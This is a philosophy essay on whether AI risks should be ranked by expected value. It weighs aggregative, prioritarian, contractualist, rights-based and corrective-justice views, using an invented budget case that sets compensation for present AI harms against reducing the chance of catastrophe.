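# Prioritarian, rights-based and corrective-justice objections to ranking AI risks by expected value

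## The expected-value comparison of AI harms and the example used throughout

Artificial intelligence already injures people, and many researchers think it could one day kill billions. Governments, charities and AI companies have limited money for either problem and must decide which to address first. One method is to rank harms by expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability, adding the results across everyone affected, and putting the largest total first. Under this method, a tiny cut in the chance of a catastrophe can outrank certain relief for people AI has already harmed, because a catastrophe would kill so many. Whether that ranking is right is a question of moral philosophy as much as forecasting, because it depends on whether one person's gain can make up for another person's loss.

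### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present AI harms are the injuries and wrongs that AI systems, or the making of them, already cause. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists the usual ones: biased systems and their effect on social justice, misinformation spread through deepfakes, breaches of privacy, disputes over intellectual property, and AI's energy use and carbon emissions. For example, in January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his licence photograph to shop surveillance footage. They held him for about 30 hours, and the city settled his lawsuit in 2024.

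The literature on such harms may make their frequency seem clearer than it is. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, thinks discriminatory algorithms have so far done less damage than a reader of that literature would have feared, and gives part of the credit to the researchers who predicted the damage early and pressed for fixes.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths on a vast scale, up to human extinction. The threshold varies between writers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. "Existential risk" is a related term. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, adopt a definition that covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, so an event could be existential without killing everyone.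 They also mention the best-known public warning, a 2023 statement by signatories including leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Estimates of this risk vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% over a century, which he gets by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley say their own estimate is close to his. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was 5%. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence, whereas experts who offer a probability of extinction from AI would readily admit that they are guessing.

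### Expected value, aggregation and the separateness of persons

Decision theorists have a standard formula for choosing under risk. If an option A can lead to outcomes o₁ to oₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u measures how desirable each outcome is, then

EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

This is expected utility, a probability-weighted average. Someone who maximises it always picks the option with the highest expected utility. In moral philosophy, expected value has the same form, with u standing for how good the outcome is.

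The formula treats a catastrophe like any other outcome, weighting its badness by its probability, so a large enough chance of a modest gain can justify a small enough risk of ruin. The formula is also linear in probability. In Stefánsson's example, cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 0.51 to 0.50 is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 0.01 to zero, though he doubts that everyone will agree when the stakes are that high.

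The expected-value formula does not determine what makes one outcome better than another. The usual method ranks outcomes by aggregation, which means adding up benefits and harms across different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. These two steps can be accepted separately. Someone could maximise expected value but deny that an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. Someone could also accept the sum for known outcomes but object to multiplying it by tiny probabilities.

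Adding across people is the more disputed step. Adding within a single life is widely accepted. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an essay from an online guide to utilitarianism, gives the example of an unpleasant dentist visit that is worth it because it spares the same person more pain later. Utilitarians, who judge acts by total well-being, apply the same reasoning across lives and will impose a loss on one person to spare others a greater one. The essay quotes John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The dental patient is compensated by her own later benefit, but someone who bears a loss so that another person may gain is not compensated at all. Robert Nozick made a similar complaint about using one person for another's benefit.

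### Before and after the outcome is known

Risk adds a further complication because a policy can be judged either ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how people end up in each possible outcome. Stefánsson shows the difference with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village that would have great trouble attracting new ones. In his first example, exactly one of the doctors dies under option A, with even odds as to which. Under option B, they either both die or both live, again at even odds.

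| Option | Ann's risk of death | Bob's risk of death | Chance of losing both | Chance of losing neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ann and Bob each have a one-half chance of dying under either option, so neither has any reason ex ante to prefer A or B. The options differ only ex post. Under B they always share the same fate, which might appeal to someone who cares about equality of outcome, but B also has a one-half chance of leaving the village without a doctor.

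In the second example the prospects themselves differ.

| Option | Ann's risk of death | Bob's risk of death | Chance of losing both | Chance of losing neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under C, Ann is certain to die and the other doctor is safe. D gives each doctor an independent one-half chance of death. Someone who wants to spread risk fairly will lean towards D, but D brings back a one-in-four chance that both doctors die.

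All four options have one expected death, so a planner who counted only expected deaths would be indifferent between A and B, and between C and D. The planner could reasonably reply that losing the last doctor is a further harm, and that including it in the sum makes A better than B and C better than D. This reply accounts for the village's loss, which is a real effect on other people. It doesn't account for the idea that Ann has a complaint about C because she alone bears the risk. Her complaint is about who bears the harm, and a total doesn't include that information.

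### Two arguments for putting catastrophe first

The more ambitious argument includes everyone who might ever live. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that what matters most about what we do today is its impact on the far future. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, but they also calculate with 10¹⁸ and with a deliberately restricted 10¹⁴, for a future in which humanity never leaves the Earth and no digital minds exist. Even on the restricted figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

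They then compare spending on bednets with spending on reducing AI risk. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, a hundredth of Ord's figure, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. That spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 then has the same expected value as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the middle one and 100 on the restricted one.

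The argument depends heavily on treating the absence of future people as a loss. Someone who thinks nobody is worse off for never having existed will not accept this as a reason that extinction is bad. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an AI takeover need not mean an empty future, since a huge population might live on under a machine's rule, and the question would then be how well those beings live. This reply preserves part of the argument but makes it depend on a more speculative scenario.

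They acknowledge another weak point, which they call fanaticism. Suppose one can save a thousand people for sure, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Their first reply uses a sequence of gambles constructed by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in which each gamble offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must at some step refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds, which also looks wrong. Their second reply is that society's actual odds are not that small. People wear helmets to guard against risks of about one in a million, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles, and a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is well above that. They concede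 that the odds may be a good deal worse for a single donor.

Shulman and Thornley think governments cannot use the longtermist argument at all, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They rely instead on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules, and argue that the interests of people now alive are enough to justify reducing risk.

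They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such an event would kill at least 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to 181,500 lives saved in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life, meaning what people will pay for small reductions in risk that together add up to one life, is $7 million. At that price the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion,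 which still exceeds the cost.

The weakest part of the comparison is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgment, not a measurement, although they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The figures also combine three dangers, with AI accounting for perhaps $10 billion of the cost, so they do not show what AI safety work would achieve by itself.

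Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 a life, which is cheap by the standards of American regulation but twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Cost-benefit analysis therefore makes a good case that governments should spend far more on catastrophic risk than they do, but it does not show that such spending beats every way of helping people who are in trouble now.

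### Why anyone should add up

The oldest reason for adding up harms across people is impartiality. R. M. Hare, in a passage that *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes, argues that equal concern for all people means giving equal weight to their interests, and that utilitarianism asks for this. On his account, the utilitarian recognizes that people are separate but treats everyone's interests as a prudent person treats her own, present and future. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, likewise rejects the charge that adding across people fails to take their separateness seriously. Impartiality rules out ignoring a person because she is a stranger or one of many, but it is less obvious that it requires a sum. One could weigh each person's interests equally by comparing them one against one, without adding them, so a defender of totals needs a further argument.

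John Harsanyi, an economist, supplied an argument of that kind in 1953. Imagine someone who must choose between social arrangements without knowing which person she will turn out to be. Harsanyi supposes that she has, in the words that *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reproduces, "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". With N people in the society, her chance of being any given one of them is 1/N. If she is rational in the standard sense, she maximises her expected utility, which is

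(1/N) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)

and this is simply the average of everyone's utility. Where the population is the same size on every option, the highest average is also the highest total. Ignorance makes her impartial and prudence makes her add, so Harsanyi concludes that an impartial judge should add too.

Critics dispute a few steps of the argument. Rawls used the same device, which he called the veil of ignorance, but he did not let the choosers assume equal odds, and he concluded that they would look first to the worst position in society. A chooser might also be more cautious about risk than the standard theory allows. Those who stress the separateness of persons will object to the set-up itself, because a chooser who accepts a small chance of misery for a large chance of comfort gambles with her own prospects, while a policy-maker who does the same gives the misery to one person and the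 comfort to others. Still, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails, and there is some case for each of them.

Stefánsson mentions two further reasons for maximising expected utility. One is that a person who does so can expect to do better in the long run. The other is that the rule follows from a small set of principles of rational preference; *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* derives it from four. The long-run reason is strong for a health service or a road agency, which makes thousands of similar decisions and can expect its average results to be close to the expected value. It is much weaker for catastrophes. A programme with a one-in-ten-million chance of averting one would need about seven million repetitions to have even odds of averting a single catastrophe, and an extinction would end the repetitions. The case for maximising expected utility there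 has to rest mainly on the argument from principles, which does not depend on repetition.

### The budget case

Real decisions about AI involve both moral and factual disagreements. An invented example can isolate the moral ones by stipulating the facts. Suppose a public fund can pay for only one of two programmes, Remedy and Safeguard. Well-being is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, where death counts as 0.

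Remedy helps 3,000 people whom AI systems have badly harmed, and is certain to raise each of them from 25 to 49. Safeguard removes a one-in-ten-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would take 8 billion people from 100 to 0.

| | People | Change for each | Probability | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | 3,000 | 24 | 1 | 72,000 |
| Safeguard | 8 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 80,000 |

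Safeguard's 80,000 units correspond to 800 expected deaths averted, and its expected value is 8,000 units higher than Remedy's. (If the 3,000 are among the 8 billion, they have less than 100 units each to lose, but correcting for this changes the total by only a few hundredths of a unit.) Harsanyi's chooser, who is behind the veil and has an equal chance of being any of the 8 billion people, would also prefer Safeguard, because she expects to gain 0.00001 units from it and 0.000009 from Remedy.

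The programmes differ much more from either standpoint on risk, ex ante or ex post, than they do in their totals. Ex ante, Remedy gives each of its 3,000 beneficiaries 24 units, while Safeguard lowers the chance of dying by one in ten million for each of 8 billion people, which is worth 0.00001 units per person. Ex post, Safeguard will almost certainly have changed nothing, but otherwise it will have saved everyone.

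All these figures are stipulated rather than estimated. They put the totals close together so that a modest moral consideration can change the ranking, but small changes in the figures can therefore affect it too. If the chance of catastrophe were nine in a hundred million, the programmes would tie, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere near that precisely. The near-tie also depends on counting only people now alive. If 10¹⁴ future lives, each valued at 100 units, depended on the same one-in-ten-million chance, Safeguard would be worth a billion units more, and no plausible adjustment to Remedy's figures could make up the difference.

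The single budget is also an assumption. Jecker and colleagues worry that headlines about extinction draw attention away from immediate harms, especially harms to groups that are already disadvantaged, and Lazar describes attention as a zero-sum resource. The evidence Häggström collects tentatively suggests otherwise. One study of the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 found that attention and resources for AI ethics had grown substantially, though other causes may explain the growth. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for work on present harms. A fund that can pay for both programmes should usually do so, but the moral question remains for money that can go to only one.

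There are three families of objection to giving that money to Safeguard merely because its total is larger. The first concerns how gains to different people combine. It includes prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which tests principles by the objections that single individuals could raise to them. The second, rights-based views, adds a demand for equal respect and constraints that forbid wronging someone even when doing so would prevent more harm. The third, corrective justice, adds remedial duties, under which whoever wrongfully caused a loss owes repair to the person who suffered it.

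## Whether more expected deaths should count for more

Safeguard's total is the sum of a tiny gain for each of 8 billion people, so it counts as large only if the number of people affected matters. The cleanest test of whether it does is a case where everyone's loss is the same. If each person stands to lose her life, the options differ only in how many people die.

### Taurek's case for tossing a coin

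Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrows a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five, but Taurek disagrees.

1. If the owner has a duty to save the five, it is because five deaths are a worse outcome than one.
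2. An outcome is worse for someone, or relative to someone's purposes. Taurek cannot give a satisfactory account of what "worse, period" would mean.
3. Each of the five would lose his life if David lived, and David would lose his if they lived. Nobody dies five times, so none of the five would lose more than David.
4. An owner who cares equally about all six therefore has no reason to prefer either group.
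5. Someone with equal concern and no reason for a preference should give each person the same chance, and a coin toss does that.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Taurek defends it by arguing that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. He would also rescue five objects from a fire rather than one, if each were equally valuable, because objects matter to him for the value he puts on them. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and that loss is no greater when others die too.

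*Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka 2000) explains that tossing a coin is appealing because David gets no chance if the owner simply saves the larger group, which can look like a failure to treat him with equal concern and respect. Taurek says he would still toss the coin with fifty people on one side and one on the other. Another philosopher, Sanders, applies the rule to one person against ten billion, which still gives everyone a fifty-fifty chance.

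### Parfit's reply

Taurek's second argument is that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone, so a third party may also choose to give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake. Philosophers call such a permission agent-relative, and it does not extend to bystanders. If it did, a bystander would be allowed to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this consequence, but few others will.

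Parfit then argues that if no outcome is ever simply worse than another, and the only reason to prevent an outcome is that it is worse, then nobody has a reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everyone. So Taurek has to accept that some outcomes are worse than others and give a separate reason for denying that five deaths are worse than one. His reason is that David would show no moral defect in preferring his own survival. But a decent person can prefer the worse outcome if he would die in the better one.

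Parfit points out that people who add pains together claim that fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are one. Everyone understands this claim about headaches in a single life, and it means the same thing when the headaches belong to fifty people. If a sum of pain counted only when one person felt all of it, we could just as well say that it counted only when she felt it all at one moment, and nobody accepts that.

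Parfit allows that there is some reason to toss a coin to decide whom to save, but he thinks the extra lives outweigh it. David's claim loses through bad luck, and a toss would only redistribute the bad luck. Parfit bases his own case for counting numbers on equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

These replies show that adding deaths makes sense. They do less to show that an impartial person has to add them, because Taurek ends his article by claiming that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern, the value Parfit appeals to. The strongest objection to Taurek is probably his verdict itself, which is very hard to accept when the choice is fifty lives against one, and harder still when it is ten billion against one.

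### Contractualism and the tie-breaking argument

Many philosophers who distrust adding up people's claims still think we should save five people rather than one. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the best-known attempt to get that result without adding. On this view an act is wrong if, for every principle that would permit it, some individual could reasonably reject that principle. Objections must come from individuals, so a group has no objection beyond those of its members. The natural way to apply the test is pairwise comparison, which sets individual claims against each other one at a time. In a later article Otsuka traces that method to Thomas Nagel.

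Pairwise comparison seems to lead Scanlon back to the view he wants to avoid, Taurek's view that the numbers don't count. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, uses a smaller version of the drug case in which Alan needs all the medicine and Bob and Christine need half each. Alan's claim ties with Bob's and with Christine's.

Scanlon answers by treating Christine as a tie-breaker. If only Alan and Bob are in danger, the rescuer must save one of them and may choose either. If Christine can be saved along with Bob, but the rescuer may still save Alan instead, she decides exactly as she would have without Christine. Christine can object that such a principle gives weight to saving Alan's and Bob's lives but none to saving hers. She makes this objection on her own behalf alone, so a contractualist can accept it. Frances Kamm argues along similar lines.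 She balances Alan's interest against Bob's, so Christine's unopposed interest decides whom to save.

Otsuka objects that Christine's claim, compared with Alan's alone, only produces another tie. It breaks the tie between Alan and Bob because Bob's claim already offsets Alan's, so the rescuer is combining Bob's and Christine's claims. Pairwise comparison was supposed to exclude such group claims.

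Doggett objects instead that Christine's presence changes something even if the rescuer may save either side, because he may now save her and must do so if he saves Bob. Suppose Diane joins Bob and Christine. Scanlon's principle already required the rescuer to help that side, so her presence changes only whom he must save once he gets there, yet nobody concludes that the principle gives her too little weight. Insisting that Christine's presence must create a requirement to save the larger group merely asserts the conclusion.

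Both objections seem right. Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book on this question seemed to him the "least satisfactory" (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). A recent manuscript, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, proposes a repair called No Multiplicity. Under this principle, a rescuer who saves Alan can justify her choice to Bob by pointing to the death Alan would otherwise suffer, but she cannot use that same death again to justify it to Christine. This gives the right result without appealing to a sum. A follower of Taurek will ask why a justification that is good enough for Bob is not also good enough for Christine. The manuscript's reply, that reusing it smacks of double-counting, comes close to what Otsuka suspected in Scanlon's argument.

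### Lotteries

A weighted lottery, which gives each group a chance proportional to its size, is a middle position between tossing a coin and simply saving the larger group. Jens Timmermann reaches the same odds without having to compare groups, through a lottery among individuals. In the drug case, the owner draws one of the six names and saves that person. If the name belongs to one of the five, enough of the drug is left for the other four, so she saves them as well.

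| Rule | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Individual or weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The weighted lottery answers the complaint that the extra person makes no difference, since each additional person changes the odds by the same amount. Scanlon still rejects it. He argues that the reason for weighting the odds is that saving each person has positive value, and that once the rescuer has fully taken this into account, she has no reason to leave the decision to chance. Others think fairness can occasionally justify tossing a coin. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006) concludes that numbers do count, but suggests that tossing a coin may be right when choosing between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, since the value of the toss may outweigh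 one extra life.

When the groups are very unequal, the lottery is hardly different from counting lives. Between one person and 8 billion, it gives the one person about one chance in 8 billion. Only the coin toss gives a radically different result, and in such a case it is the hardest of these rules to accept.

### From certain deaths to expected deaths

In all these cases, the people the rescuer leaves behind are certain to die, which is not true of Safeguard. Suppose, in a variant of the budget case, that Remedy would save 800 people who will otherwise die. Safeguard prevents 800 expected deaths, so a planner who counts only expected deaths is indifferent between them. A third threat helps to show what expected deaths leave out. Imagine a pollutant that gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-ten-million risk of death.

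| Threat | Risk to each person exposed | Number who die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 1, for 800 people | 800 | 800 |
| Pollutant | 1 in 10 million, for 8 billion people | Almost certainly between 700 and 900 | 800 |
| AI catastrophe | 1 in 10 million, for 8 billion people | Almost certainly 0, otherwise 8 billion | 800 |

Before the outcome is known, the pollutant and the catastrophe pose the same risk to each person. But removing the pollutant will almost certainly save about 800 people, while removing the risk of catastrophe will almost certainly save nobody.

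The arguments for saving the greater number do not carry over easily. Scanlon's tie-breaker applies only when claims are tied, and the claim of someone who faces certain death is not tied with that of someone who faces a one-in-ten-million risk. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* uses sums of money to show how narrow the tie-breaker is. It seems right to give Alice $1,000 rather than give Carol $900, and also right to give $900 each to Bob and Carol rather than $1,000 to Alice. But Alice's and Carol's claims are not tied in the first choice, so Bob's claim cannot act as a tie-breaker in the second.

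Taurek's method probably favours the 800. He compares what each person stands to lose with what any other person stands to lose, and says he would help the one with more at stake if the gap were so large that the other ought to give way himself. The gap between certain death and a one-in-ten-million risk of death must be large enough if any is, since people take risks that small to run errands. But the size of the group plays no part in this reasoning, so a single person facing certain death would have the same priority over the 8 billion as the 800 would. Contractualists also disagree about how to discount claims for risk. One version, which Rüger criticises in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), measures each person's claim by a policy's expected value for that person before the outcome is known.

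### Keeney's definition and catastrophe aversion

Some people think the catastrophe deserves priority precisely because all its deaths would come at once. Ralph Keeney gave a definition in 1980 that isolates this feature, and Stefánsson sets it out. Let (p, k) be a probability p of k deaths. Then (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if

pk = p′k′ and k > k′

One risk is more catastrophic than another if their expected deaths are equal but the first concentrates them in a less likely, larger loss. For example, a 1 in 10 million chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 8 billion people is more catastrophic than the certain loss of 800 people. This definition only classifies risks, and catastrophe aversion is the further view that society should do more to prevent the more catastrophic of two such risks.

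Public reactions often fit that view. When a train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, the country held two days of national mourning and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Road accidents in Austria killed 552 people in one year, and people treated the falling annual toll as good news.

The most persuasive reason for the difference is that concentrated losses can disrupt a society in ways that scattered losses don't, but a planner can add that damage to the total, as in the case of the two village doctors. This reason also fits extinction poorly, because no society would remain to suffer the disruption, so the extra loss would have to lie in the absence of future people.

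Another reason rests on Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. If catastrophes differ in kind from other harms, expected utility may be the wrong tool for them. Stefánsson objects that people cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, accepting some risk of being killed for a trivial gain.

Aversion to catastrophe can also worsen everyone's prospects. If a society accepts 880 deaths from the pollutant to avoid 800 expected deaths from the catastrophe, the deaths are less concentrated, but each person's risk of death rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.1 in 10 million. Equality of outcome doesn't support this choice either, since a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one worse off than anyone else. Martin Peterson defines a catastrophe as any outcome below some threshold of utility, and proves that aversion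 to catastrophe in this sense violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory.

Keeney's definition is also hard to apply to AI, because it needs precise probabilities and nobody has them. Stefánsson suggests that a decision-maker who knows only that a catastrophe is possible might use the maxmin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That would favour Safeguard as the budget case describes it, since Safeguard removes the catastrophe altogether. A real safety programme would only make the catastrophe less likely, so extinction would be the worst outcome of both options and the rule would not favour either.

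### Agreeing to save more people in advance

Taurek does allow numbers to matter in one way. He imagines a volcanic eruption on an island, with many people waiting for rescue in the north and a handful in the south. The Coast Guard captain has one ship and, having read Taurek, tosses a coin and heads south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he bases it on an agreement among the islanders, who own the ship together and have equal claims on it. If none of them knows where he will be when the volcano erupts, each has the best chance of survival under a policy of saving as many as possible. In the drug case, a person who didn't know which of the six she would be would have a 5/6 chance of survival if the owner saved the five, and only 1/2 with the coin. She can agree to the policy without accepting that one person's death is a smaller loss than five deaths.

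A public body that funds AI safety is more like the Coast Guard than the drug's owner, because citizens pay for it jointly and have equal claims on its protection. Suppose it sets its policy before anyone knows who the 800 will be. Each of the 8 billion then has a one-in-ten-million chance of being among them, the same as the risk that Safeguard would remove. Everyone would be indifferent between the programmes, and if either prevented more expected deaths, everyone would prefer that one. Under these conditions, ranking by expected deaths doesn't require adding up harms across people, because each person would choose that ranking for herself.

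The agreement breaks down when people know their positions. Taurek considers an island where a minority lives permanently in the south. They would not see a policy of always sailing north as giving them an equal claim, and they might hold out for lower premiums or some other compensation. Parfit answers a similar complaint by saying that the majority should pay the minority's share, but a refund is little use to someone who is certain to die. The 800 are in the southerners' position once they know who they are, and so are Remedy's original 3,000, whom AI systems have already harmed. Harsanyi sets this knowledge aside by asking his chooser to imagine that she could be anyone, whereas Taurek relies only on ignorance that people actually have. Taurek's concession therefore covers a budget that a public body sets in advance for harms that could fall on anyone, but gives much less support to moving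 money away from known victims.

Taurek also doubts that the agreement extends to outsiders. If the islanders send their ship to help a poorer island whose people did not pay for it, he thinks a policy of going first to the larger port fails to show equal concern for people in the smaller one. A national AI safety budget also protects billions of foreigners who did not pay for it, but his complaint has little force against spending to prevent extinction, because everyone faces the same risk and no smaller group is passed over. A private donor is like the drug's owner, who in Taurek's view has no duty to save the larger number. He makes an exception for special obligations, and an AI company that had injured the 800 would plausibly have one to them.

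## Many minor harms against a few severe ones

Most choices between AI harms involve losses of different sizes, and in those cases the number of people affected may matter less, or not at all. Scanlon's best-known example is the Transmitter Room, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand and giving him very painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left and a huge audience. Jones's injury won't get worse if they wait, but the pain will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching.

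Contractualism supports this verdict because no single viewer could complain of anything nearly as bad as an hour of that pain. A planner who adds up harms can agree with Scanlon while the audience is small. But each viewer's annoyance adds something to her total, so if the audience were large enough, she would leave Jones in pain.

### Full, no and partial aggregation

Under full aggregation, enough small harms can outweigh any severe one, whereas without aggregation the strongest single claim always wins. Partial aggregation lets us add claims together only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest opposing claim.

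Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, distinguishes these positions with two questions about the manager of a public health budget, who could save one young adult from dying of appendicitis. Is there any number of people she should save from paraplegia instead? Is there any number she should spare a mild, day-long headache instead?

| Position | Enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death? | Enough headaches outweigh a death? |
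|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes |
| Partial aggregation | Yes | No |
| No aggregation | No | No |

In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% gave the partial aggregator's answers, 31.2% answered no to both questions, and 4.1% answered yes to both. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in the subject were over-represented. The result shows that partial aggregation appeals to people beyond the few philosophers who have defended it in print, but it does not show that most of the public holds this view.

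### The Aggregate Relevant Claims view

Voorhoeve's own version of partial aggregation, which he first set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), has four steps.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. Her claim is stronger the more she would gain, and the worse off she would be without the gain.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
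4. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The third step needs a test of which claims are strong enough, and Voorhoeve bases his on what people may do for themselves. Suppose someone is about to become paraplegic and a stranger is about to die, both from natural causes, and the first person can prevent only one. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but he may save his own legs instead. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger. A claim is relevant if the person who holds it would be permitted to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim in a one-to-one choice. An outsider can sympathise with someone who presses such a claim, but not with someone who asks to be spared a headache when a stranger could be saved from death.

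Voorhoeve means this test to respect two ways of treating people as equals: adding up everyone's claims and comparing them pairwise. His rule allows claims to be added up, but never to satisfy claims that their own holders ought to give up.

### An hour each, or a livelihood each

The budget case can be adapted to test this view. Suppose one programme would save 3,000 people from losing their livelihoods to an AI system. Each would otherwise lose 24 units of well-being, so the total benefit is 72,000 units, the same as for Remedy. For the same money, another programme would save 50 million people from wasting an hour each on faulty or deceptive AI products. If an hour is worth 0.002 units, the second programme produces 100,000 units, and a planner who ranks by totals will choose it.

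On Voorhoeve's view, the 50 million claims are irrelevant because someone who could save a stranger's livelihood by giving up an hour, when nobody else could help, would be wrong to refuse. The 3,000 would still take priority if the 50 million were 50 billion. The verdict changes if each person in the larger group has more to lose. Assuming that well-being falls in proportion to the hours lost, the table shows how many people it would take to equal the 3,000 if a planner simply added up the losses.

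| Loss to each person | Units each | May she put her own loss first? | People needed to match the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.002 | No | 36 million |
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.08 | Unclear | 900,000 |
| Three months' work (500 hours) | 1 | Probably | 72,000 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 4 | Yes | 18,000 |

There is a jump in the second column. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours. If each person loses 39 hours, no number of people can outweigh the 3,000, but if each loses 40, 50 million people outweigh them more than fifty times over. It seems strange that one more hour each should make that much difference. Voorhoeve could give weaker claims gradually less weight instead of excluding them, but if an hour keeps any fixed weight above zero, enough hours will again outweigh a livelihood.

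### Small harms that recur

Most AI harms may be small. Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that such harms are often small and invisible, which lets them add up across millions or even billions of people while escaping regulators. She sorts them into harms to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and argues that they get worse when nobody is accountable for them and when the systems are too opaque for anyone to notice and correct the damage. After comparing the law in the United States, the European Union and Japan, she concludes that it either misses some kinds of harm or ignores their cumulative effect.

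Partial aggregation treats harms that accumulate in one life very differently from harms spread across many. If 520 people lose an hour each, nobody has a claim stronger than 0.002 units. If one person loses an hour every week for ten years, she loses 520 hours, and her claim is about 1.04 units. That is as strong as the claim of someone who loses three months' work all at once, so it is probably relevant to a ruined livelihood. About 69,000 people with claims of that size would match the 3,000. Recurrence can also make each loss more harmful, since an employer may excuse one late report but not fifty. Adding up one person's losses doesn't violate the separateness of persons, because they all fall within a single life.

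The view's result depends on what counts as one choice. Suppose the fund faces the same decision every week for ten years, with the same 50 million users and a new group of 3,000 workers each time. If it decides week by week, it faces one-hour claims every time and always saves the livelihoods, which over 520 weeks come to 1.56 million, worth 37.4 million units. But if it sets a single policy for the decade, each user has a claim of 1.04 units. Claims of that size are probably relevant, and their total of 52 million units outweighs the livelihoods. A fund that knows the harm will recur should judge the whole policy, because what matters to each user is everything she will lose by it. But then the view can't be applied until someone decides how long a policy lasts.

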